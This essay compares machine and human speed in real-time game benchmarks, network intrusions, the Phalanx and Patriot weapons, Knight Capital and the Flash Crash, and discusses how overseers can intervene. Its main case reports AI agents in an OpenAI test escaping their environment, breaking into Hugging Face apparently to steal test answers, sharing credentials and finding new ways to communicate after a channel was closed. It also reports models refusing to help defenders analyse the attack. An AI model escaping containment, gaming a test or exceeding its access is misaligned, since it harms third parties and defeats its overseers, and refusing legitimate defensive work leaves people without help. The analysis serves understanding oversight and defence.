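| Tetris | 57.08 | 26.65 | 0.00 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 25.70 | 0.63 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 41.59 | 0.10 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 6.93 | 2.00 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 28.31 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

Sol wins in five of the six types when the game is paused, but loses in all six when it is live. Its score of 0.12 in Snake corresponds to one piece of food in ten games.

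The reversal comes from what Pan and colleagues call action age. If a model observes the game at time *t*ₒ, answers at *t*ᵣ, and the game applies the answer at *t*ₐ, then

response latency = *t*ᵣ − *t*ₒ

action age = *t*ₐ − *t*ₒ

The two differ when an answer has to wait for the game's next step. An action succeeds or fails in the world as it is at *t*ₐ, but the model chose it for the world as it was at *t*ₒ. The live snake moves 1.5 times a second, and Sol's median response in Snake took 14 seconds, so the snake had typically moved about 21 squares before an answer arrived. Sol's turn may have been the best one for the original position, but the snake was no longer there. Pausing the game makes the action age zero in game time, however long the model takes, and so rewards Sol for its reasoning without penalising it for the delay.

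Jev's median response in Snake took a third of a second, about half a move. Its score still fell from 39.65 with the game paused to 14.98 in live play, so even a short delay can lower the score sharply when one wrong turn ends the game. When Pan and colleagues ran the games 1.5 times and twice as fast, Jev's average dropped to about 10.9 and then 6.6. Bird was the only game in which Jev did about as well live as paused. In Bird, the model picks a whole schedule of flaps, which continues until its next response. Pan and colleagues suggest that planning ahead protects it, but they did not test this separately.

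Speed alone didn't produce good play. The fastest of the 13 models, at a quarter of a second on average, scored 7.42. The best live score, 16.62, went to StartLux 27B, one of the slower decision models, which took 0.82 seconds. Occasional long delays also hurt play. In Mario, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its developer promotes for quick answers, typically responded in 0.88 seconds, but one response in twenty took 13.6 seconds or longer. If each response independently has a 5% chance of being that slow, the chance of 100 responses without such a delay is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

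RealtimeBench has no human scores, so it compares machines only with each other. A person can react well within the time between two moves of the live snake, though, and Sol can't. The models also received text, and interpreting a picture would have taken them longer. But Sol's response time of 19 seconds depends on how much reasoning its users set it to do and on the hardware and network. It would have to respond about 36 times as fast to match Jev.

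*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal in a war game between two language models. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches when the players took turns, but only 21% in real time, where it came 17th out of 18. The two rankings include different opponents, so a cleaner comparison is between two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B. With turns, the version that reasons at length won 50% of its matches and the version that answers directly won 23%. In real time, the reasoning version won 42% and the direct version won 73%. A model that reasons slowly can still do well in real time, however. GLM-4.6 came fourth with turns and first in real time, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its running on very efficient servers.

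The best balance between speed and quality depends on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made language models faster by storing their numbers less precisely, which also makes them worse. In the fighting game Street Fighter, the win rate rose as the models got faster, then fell because the fastest versions made too many bad moves. Accuracy mattered more in simulated share trading, which used prices at one-second intervals. In the London races, a model that needed half a second would have lost by 50,000 to 100,000 times the usual margin, so trading firms have no use for a language model during a race.

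### Joining a fast actor to a slow thinker

If one model reasons well but slowly and another acts in time, a designer can try running them together or having the slow one teach the fast one between attempts.

Wen and colleagues took the first route with their system, AgileThinker. A planning model reasons without interruption about a position that may already be out of date. Near the end of each game step, a second model reads the newest position and whatever the planner has written so far, then picks an action. The test games were Snake, a road-crossing game and a cooking game with a partner, all scored from 0 to 1.

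As Wen and colleagues shortened the time per step, the planner's score on its own fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the pair's fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. As they made the games harder instead, the reactive model's score on its own fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and the pair's from 0.88 to 0.50. The pair therefore degrades more slowly than either model alone. However, the games are "real time" only loosely, because even the fastest condition allowed 4,000 tokens between steps, which is 40 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

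Pan and colleagues took the second route, using Sol to teach Jev. Jev plays without Sol's help. Afterwards, Sol studies recordings of Jev's failures, returns to saved positions in a paused game and tries alternatives. It then writes short instructions, such as letting go of the jump button before jumping again in Mario, or keeping an escape route open in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev tries a draft at live speed and Sol revises it. The instructions take effect only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of tasks.

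Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game, for about $24 in fees. That is close to the 28.31 Jev scored in paused games without teaching, but well below Sol's 43.85. Practice was essential. After one round, Jev averaged 19.35 when both Sol and Jev had practised, but 13.08, slightly below its starting score, when Sol wrote instructions from the recordings alone.

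The same instructions also helped three other models that Sol had never taught. The smaller StartLux model rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 64. The larger one improved on average but got worse in two games. These gains all came in the games the instructions were written for, so they are not evidence that a fast model can apply the lessons in a new setting.

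*System-One RSI* (Fu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts the lessons into the fast model itself. A team of reasoning agents labels recordings of fights in commercial action games, retrains a model that processes the screen image, and writes the rules that turn the model's outputs into key presses. In *Zenless Zone Zero*, the system took about 230 milliseconds per decision, almost exactly the average reaction time in Rotorua. It won two of five fights before training and all five afterwards. (The paper's introduction gives the earlier success rate as 25%, which doesn't match two wins out of five.) If training had made no difference, seven wins in ten fights would still split this unevenly about one time in six. In *Black Myth: Wukong*, the system won none of ten fights before training and ten of fifteen afterwards. That change is too large to be luck, but the rules for acting also changed, so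 the trained model may explain only part of the improvement.

Fu and colleagues also propose running three copies of the model in turn, so that a new decision arrives about three times as often. Each decision would still be based on an observation as old as before.

It isn't settled whether a two-part system is better than a single model. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained one small language model in games that kept running while it reasoned, starting slowly and speeding up. The model received new observations as it reasoned, so it could revise its decision partway through. When they cut the time between game steps from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks, while a version of AgileThinker lost 60%. On a Snake task at the fastest setting, the model scored 0.02 after training in paused games and 0.85 after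 the full live training. Their AgileThinker used the same small model, trained in paused games, so the comparison provides little evidence about what two large models could do together. The results do suggest that current models are slow partly because their training never penalised slowness.

### One system with two speeds

The systems in these experiments think and react at different speeds relative to people, unlike Vinge's prisoner, who does both a million times faster than the guards. Sol takes 19 seconds to respond, about 80 times as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal. In that time an expert typist could write 38 words, and a model generating 100 tokens a second could write about 1,400. Jev, under Sol's instruction, reacts in half a second, but it can't change its general approach until someone or something has studied the last game and written new instructions.

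So an overseer has to consider each speed separately. The speed of the reflex determines whether a person can stop a single action, and nobody could approve each of Jev's jumps. The speed of the slower cycle determines how quickly the system can get round an obstacle its instructions don't cover, such as a new rule or a guard who behaves unexpectedly. A system with a fast reflex and a slow cycle is dangerous mainly when its existing instructions are wrong. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast actor could apply a harmful instruction many times before anyone intervenes.

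The slower cycle also gives people a chance to intervene. Sol's lessons for Jev are a few sentences of plain English, which a person could read and approve before Jev uses them, much as an official approves an action envelope. Such review is harder in the other designs. In Fu and colleagues' system, a person could read the rules that choose the key presses, but not what the retrained model has learned to detect. In AgileThinker, the planner's reasoning reaches the actor during the game, so a reviewer would have to pause the game to approve it first.

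## Whether speed decides attacks on computer networks

People who say that intruders have become too fast for human defenders usually cite breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another system inside it. Until that move, defenders can contain the intruder by disconnecting one machine, but afterwards they have to find every machine the intruder has reached.

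### How fast intruders spread

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells network defences, put the average breakout time of financially motivated criminals at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports a 65% increase in speed from 2024, so the 2024 average was about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65). CrowdStrike's earlier reports gave 62 minutes for 2023 and 84 for 2022. The average was falling well before criminals had AI agents that could carry out much of a break-in, so AI can't explain the whole trend.

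Investigators can only work out a breakout time afterwards, from timestamps in the network's records. If defenders stop an intruder on the first machine, there is no breakout time, so the average covers only intruders who got further. The 27 seconds is a single case, and the fastest time depends on which company's customers are counted. *Attackers Now Need Just 29 Minutes to Own Your Network*, by DeepSeaX, lists a fastest time of four minutes from ReliaQuest, another security company. CrowdStrike also benefits when customers worry about speed, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

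The average intruder takes 29 minutes to move on, which gives a person already at a desk time to respond. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* cites a common target for security teams of one minute to detect an intruder, ten to investigate and 60 to put things right, and calls it obsolete. But a team that meets the first two targets has 18 minutes left to cut the machine off from the network, which is quick to do, and the cleanup can wait. If the intruder moved on after 27 seconds, the same team might not have detected the attack yet.

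The deadline is also less strict here than on the ship with an object flying at it, because an intruder who has reached a second machine hasn't necessarily done any damage yet. SecurityBrief mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes, but other intruders need hours or days to find what they want. The figures matter most when nobody is watching. If an alert arrives at three in the morning and wakes no one, nobody will respond in time, whether they have 29 minutes or 27 seconds.

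### Seventeen thousand actions

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents they were. It published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the timeline's summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seem to relate to the test.

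Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, 107.8 hours later. The five daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613, which matches the total in the interactive replay that Hugging Face published with the timeline.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average gap between actions |
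| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| Monday 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |
| Whole period | 17,613 | 22 seconds |

The 7,677 actions on the Saturday are the ones that a single reviewer would need 64 hours to read.

A person could match the average pace for a while. An ordinary typist at 51 words a minute produces about 94 characters in 22 seconds, which is enough for many commands if the typist already knows what to type. At 22 seconds each, all 17,613 actions would take 108 hours, or three people for a working week. The Saturday's actions alone would take six people, each working an eight-hour shift. If a person needed two minutes per action to read the last result and think, the whole campaign would take 587 hours, or 15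 people for a week. A government or a large criminal group could afford that much labour, though few would use it to steal the answers to a test.

These sums are rough. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, so the true number may be higher. One action can also start a program that does a great deal, and some of the actions took place on other companies' systems before the agents reached Hugging Face.

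Even so, a difference of seconds doesn't seem to have decided the outcome of the intrusion. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents went from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. That is up to 27 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but breakout time only covers reaching a second machine, and controlling several groups of servers is a much bigger achievement. SANS, which sells security training, estimates that AI attackers are about 47 times as fast as people at gaining privileges and moving between machines. This may be true of individual steps, but an attacker that performs each step quickly can still spend most of its time on steps that lead nowhere.

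### The value of cheap failures

Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions led nowhere. The company thinks agents matter because they let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. It sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups. If each group were one independent attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999⁶²⁸⁰ ≈ 99.8%, while a person who gave up after 100 attempts would succeed less than 10% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and because variations on a hopeless idea will all fail. But the calculation shows why an attacker that keeps trying can do well even when each attempt is unlikely to work.

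An agent working ten times more slowly would have made the same attempts in 45 days, giving defenders about 30 working days to notice. Speed therefore helped the agents by leaving less time for someone to catch them, but continuing after thousands of failures helped them more. A columnist reaches much the same view in SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, while arguing for faster defences. He concedes that a capable person could have found the same flaws, but thinks the agent differed in how long it could keep going.

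The agents wasted much of their effort. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that they issued incoherent commands, repeated finished tasks and often failed to hide what they were doing. A human team working this way would probably run out of money or patience.

The agents also worked in parallel. Hugging Face's disclosure describes a swarm of short-lived environments, each running part of the campaign, and in Willison's account of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the agents exchanged credentials and techniques on a shared message board. The average gap of 22 seconds between actions therefore reflects the agents' combined output, and each agent could have been quite slow. If 20 agents had been working all the time, each would have acted only about once every seven minutes.

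The strongest evidence that speed itself matters is the burst of activity on the Saturday. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security company, analyses files that the agents left in two public storage areas over 8 hours and 36 minutes that evening and night. In that time the agents took control of machines by several routes, built tools and copied out data. The article claims that a human team would normally spread this work over weeks or months, because people lie low between stages and somebody has to approve each escalation. But it didn't measure a human team, and the criminals tracked by CrowdStrike break out in half an hour on average, so they evidently don't always lie low. The comparison does suggest that the time in older attacks went on waiting. If an intruder used to wait a week for a superior's decision, removing that step saves a week, even if the rest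 of the attack goes no faster.

Attackers who lose little by failing still leave evidence that defenders can use. A decoy is a false password or server that no honest user has a reason to touch, so any contact with it is a good sign of an intruder. If one attempt in a hundred touches a decoy, an attacker making one attempt a minute has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm within five hours, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. SANS expects an agent to hit one within the first hour, and reports that Hugging Face's team wished it had set some up. A patient human intruder, who looks before touching anything, would be harder to catch this way.

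### Alerts that reached nobody

Hugging Face's software detected the intrusion while it was under way. Several layers of its defences produced warnings, and the company credits a language model that sorts such warnings with revealing the break-in. But the agents were inside for about three days before anyone detected them, according to Mexico Business News. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and noze reports that the agents' last action, early on Monday afternoon, came after the security team had cut network access.

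Accounts differ on what went wrong in between. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that an AI system connected the separate warnings but rated them too low. According to noze, the software also rated the warnings too low, but nothing connected them while the attack was running. SANS, drawing on a talk that Hugging Face gave to security managers, adds that this happened over a weekend and that the software never paged anyone on call.

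So the delay arose between the software and the people. The software produced warnings quickly enough, but the on-call staff never received a page to react to. In terms of the time budget, the response had not moved from sensing to deciding. The agents gained control of several groups of servers at 22:43 UTC on the Saturday, at the end of the climb that took under 13 hours. If the software had woken someone near the start, that person could have spent a full hour getting up, logging in and understanding the problem, and still had most of that time left.

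It was a hard judgement for software to make, though. Rob T. Lee of SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, explains that each early probe fell below the level that triggers an escalation. Lowering that level for every warning would flood the staff with false alarms. A better rule would add up weak signals, so that 50 slightly odd events from one source count as one serious event. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and the responder still decides what to do.

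The warning did reach people at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, twelve days before the first action in Hugging Face's record, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI closed a weakness that the agents were using on 4 July, but by 8 July they had found another way to communicate. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It found out after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

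OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident. The company had turned off the safeguards that block hacking for the test. Nobody can check the claim by rerunning the attack on Hugging Face, but if it is right, the most useful detector already existed and people had decided not to use it.

### What faster blocking can save

Security software has blocked some attacks without human approval for years. Mail filters stop messages that carry known malicious files, software on office computers quarantines suspicious programs, and Cloudflare's systems discard attack traffic. Many products can also disconnect a machine or suspend an account by themselves if the customer allows it. At Hugging Face, according to ZenML, automatically enforced rules about what code may run stopped the agents from slipping changes into the company's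 software.

Detection is easier to automate than blocking, because a false warning does less harm than a false block. Elastic, another security vendor, claims that its existing rules would detect several stages of an attack like this one. Such detection would be useful, but Hugging Face also had warnings, so the claim doesn't show that Elastic's customers would have stopped the agents.

There is good independent evidence that faster blocking can reduce harm when an attack spreads by itself. The computer scientist David Moore and colleagues studied Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that spread across the internet in January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the machines it could infect. During the early growth, a delay of *t* seconds multiplies the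 number of infections by

2^(t/8.5)

A one-minute delay means about 130 times as many infected machines, so no procedure that waits for a person could have contained the outbreak.

In another study that year, Moore and other colleagues simulated Code Red, an earlier and slower worm. To limit it to 1% of vulnerable machines, defenders had to respond within about 20 minutes if they blocked the addresses of infected machines. They had about two hours if they filtered the worm's own code, because one filter also stopped copies from machines nobody had yet identified. Choosing the better method gained them far more time than a person could gain by reacting faster. The simulation assumed that networks everywhere took part, so real defenders would have had less time.

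These results don't transfer directly to an intruder like the one at Hugging Face, which had to find a new way forward at each stage. Its reach grew in jumps, with long stretches of failure between them. Blocking it an hour earlier might have saved nothing or several groups of servers, depending on the hour.

### Reconstructing the attack in hours

Machine speed clearly helped Hugging Face's investigation. The company ran language-model agents over the log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from activity that only looked damaging. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. One person spending 30 seconds on each event would need 147 hours just to read the log, so the estimate is plausible, although no human team did the same job for comparison.

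Reading the logs was only part of the difficulty. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones while the agents kept testing more. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the models helped decode the rest. If investigators had stopped at the simple search, the secrets it missed would have stayed in use.

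The first models that Hugging Face tried refused to help. noze names Claude Opus and Fable, two Anthropic models whose safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, argued afterwards that defenders need tools close to the best available within hours or even minutes. Hugging Face promotes freely available models, so his argument also supports its business. Lee's more modest advice is to choose and test a model before an emergency.

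Recovery was still slow despite the quick analysis. Lee writes that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because its staff couldn't tell scattered pieces of the test's code from an intruder's hidden tools. Once analysis is fast, rebuilding servers and replacing passwords take up most of the remaining time, as Amdahl's law would predict.

### Automatic defence or ordinary precautions

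Several security specialists think the attackers' speed is a distraction. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the escape a classic failure of isolation, because OpenAI let agents that should have been separate share a component with network access. Dandotia, in *When the agent escapes*, quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures, such as giving each account only the access it needs and making credentials expire quickly. noze traces the worst moment of the intrusion to one account that a setup mistake had given far too much access.

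Precautions work however fast an attack is. Slammer was about as fast as an attack can be, but six months earlier Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm used, and a machine with the fix was safe without anyone reacting.

Naming the decisive mistake after an attack is much easier than avoiding every such mistake beforehand. Suppose a network has ten possible weak points, and each has a 95% chance of being secure. An intruder with time to try two of them finds an opening about 10% of the time. One that tries all ten finds an opening about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The same precautions protect less against an attacker that has time to try every weak point. Hugging Face draws this conclusion in its timeline, as quoted by noze: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

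Ordinary precautions would therefore probably have stopped this intrusion, but a company can't count on having taken all of them. Whether the remaining defence has to act without a person depends on what an attacker can do during the wait. Blocking at once is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

where *q* is the chance that the warning is genuine, *H* is the extra harm a real attacker does while a person decides, and *C* is the cost of blocking something innocent. Suppose a warning has a 20% chance of being genuine, a person needs 15 minutes to check it, and a real intruder would do £10,000 of extra damage in that time. The expected saving is £2,000. Disconnecting one employee's laptop by mistake might cost £100, an expected loss of £80, so the software should disconnect it and ask afterwards. Shutting down a server that customers depend on might cost £20,000, an expected loss of £16,000,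 so the software should page someone.

A faster attacker raises *H*, which puts more actions in the automatic group. A 27-second breakout justifies disconnecting laptops without asking, but not letting software shut down everything. At Hugging Face, 15 minutes was a small part of the 13 hours the agents needed, so waiting that long for a person would usually have done little harm if the software had called one. Lee's post-mortem recommends agreeing in advance on who may shut an agent down, which shortens the wait and keeps the decision with a person.

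Automatic action can also help an attacker. Dandotia describes an attack in January 2026 on Step Finance, a company that managed digital assets. The attackers took over executives' devices, and the company's trading agents had permission to move large sums without human approval. The company lost about $27 million before anyone could intervene and recovered only $4.7 million. A slower process that required human approval would have been a useful precaution.

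In the Hugging Face incident, the strongest case for acting without human approval applies to OpenAI, and it has little to do with speed. OpenAI's staff received an alert twelve days before the agents' first recorded action against Hugging Face, but they let the evaluation continue. A circuit breaker that halted any test whose agents got out of their environment would have taken that decision away from people who wanted the test to finish. Even if it had taken a day to trip, it would have stopped the evaluation eleven days before that action.

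## What happened when automatic weapons and trading systems acted first

Navies and stock exchanges handed decisions to fast machines decades before there were AI agents to supervise. Their experience is the longest record for testing the claim that rules set in advance are enough, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst failures in detail.

### A gun that fires by itself

American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun used as a last defence against missiles, since 1980. One radar searches the sky around the ship. A computer uses successive echoes to calculate how fast each object is moving and whether its path leads to the ship. It ignores objects that are too slow or will miss, and if several remain, it picks the most urgent. A second radar tracks that object while the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. This radar also tracks the bullets, so the computer can measure how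 far they are missing by and correct the aim. When the object breaks up, the gun turns to the next one.

The Phalanx gun is effective to about 1,500 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 5 seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound takes a little over 2. The bullets take more than a second to travel that far. An alert officer could perhaps approve one engagement with the slower missile, but nobody could approve each shot, because the rounds leave about 13 milliseconds apart. Instead, the crew approves an action envelope when it leaves the gun in automatic mode. White (2026), of the US Army War College, lists Phalanx among the systems that already work this way.

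The rule suits the job because few harmless things fly straight at a warship at hundreds of metres a second, but the Phalanx can still fire at something harmless that fits the rule. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and a few of its bullets hit the Missouri, even though each ship's defence had worked as its designers intended.

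### What the Patriot crew could see

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It works at much longer range than Phalanx, which gives its crew more time. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base from Iraq, killing both airmen.

According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent the object an identification request, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The object met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that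 it appeared to the aircraft's crew to be working.

The crew approved this shot, and the RAF's board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, some 260 times as long as a simple human reaction. But they had very little to check the symbol against. FlightGlobal reports that some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the battery was working in "autonomous mode", cut off from the wider air-defence network. The board thought that a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

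The classification rule was also too loose. It was based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted it. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the board said the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. The board also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

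An American investigation, reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that those rules were among the causes of the shootdown.

Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile and shot it down. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). In a third case, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

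A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. A larger role alone would have achieved little in the Tornado's case, because the Patriot crew already made the final decision and got all its information from the machine. The task force also found that identification equipment performed poorly and that nobody could combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, which seems more important here. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as puzzled that nobody had properly fixed a known deficiency.

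### One error in a million

The Defense Science Board (2005) compared these losses with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two aircraft lost amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but Patriots also shot down only nine ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven things they destroyed, or 18%, were friendly. When real targets are rare, even a small chance of mistaking a friend for an enemy means that a large share of the shots are at friends.

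The same arithmetic applies to software that blocks network traffic, messages or payments. Suppose that it makes a billion decisions a day and wrongly blocks something once in a million decisions:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 wrongful blocks a day,

or one every 86 seconds. A person who made 1,000 decisions a day with the same accuracy would wrongly block something about once in three years. The software is no more careless than the person. It makes a million times as many decisions, so it produces a million times as many errors along with a million times as many correct answers. Whether 1,000 wrongful blocks a day are tolerable depends on what the software blocks and how soon someone lifts the block.

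Nobody knows in advance which 1,000 blocks are wrong. If the software blocks 10 million things a day, one block in 10,000 is a mistake, and an auditor who reads 960 blocks a day would find a mistake about every ten days. The people whose traffic is blocked find out much sooner, so a complaints line with the power to lift a block probably catches more mistakes than an audit does.

The calculation gives an average, but errors may be spread unevenly over time. Unlike people, who make different mistakes, copies of one program share its faults, so a fault may cause no errors for years and then millions in one morning.

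### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

This happened to Knight Capital, an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

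From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Then the eighth server began to process orders with the old function. With no working counter, it kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

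People had time to act here too. The first email came 89 minutes before the market opened, and senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began. They tried to find the fault while the router kept running. They reasonably suspected the new code, since it was what had changed, and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

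The firm did have a limit. The account in which the trades piled up was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't even display it, so whoever was watching had to know the number. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they grew by about

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second,

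and an automatic limit would have stopped the router within the first second. Knight's eventual loss was about 7% of its positions. On $2 million, that would have been $140,000.

Knight was also legally required to have such controls. The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that made brokers check orders automatically against limits on price, size and total exposure before sending them to the market. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

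### The Flash Crash

A single faulty program caused Knight's loss. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is harder to explain, because most of the programs involved did what their owners had set them to do.

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs the day. It was written by the staffs of two American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The times below come from its executive summary, as reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

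| New York time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automatic programme to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
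| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and then starts to rise |
| 2:45 to about 3:00 | Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapse and recover |
| 2:51 | The selling programme finishes |

The fund company's programme aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that had changed hands in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, were passing the same contracts back and forth. If the programme sells *S* contracts in a minute, and total trading is *m* times that amount, its target for the next minute is

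0.09 × *m* × *S*

The programme speeds up whenever *m* is more than about 11. In an invented example with *m* = 16, it sells 1,000 contracts in the first minute, 1,440 in the second and about 2,070 in the third. The same company had once sold 75,000 contracts in a little over five hours, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, but on 6 May it sold that many in 20 minutes.

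The fast traders weren't behaving unusually either. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared every E-mini trade that day with trades from the previous three days, and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. A limit like this protects a firm from a sudden loss, but it also meant that together they could absorb less than a tenth of what the programme was selling.

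White blames competing trading algorithms for driving the market down. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, rejects the idea that high-frequency traders directly caused the wave of selling, but says that they traded along with the fall and did not steady prices. He also notes that the fund company's programme sold half its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so the sale alone can't explain the fall.

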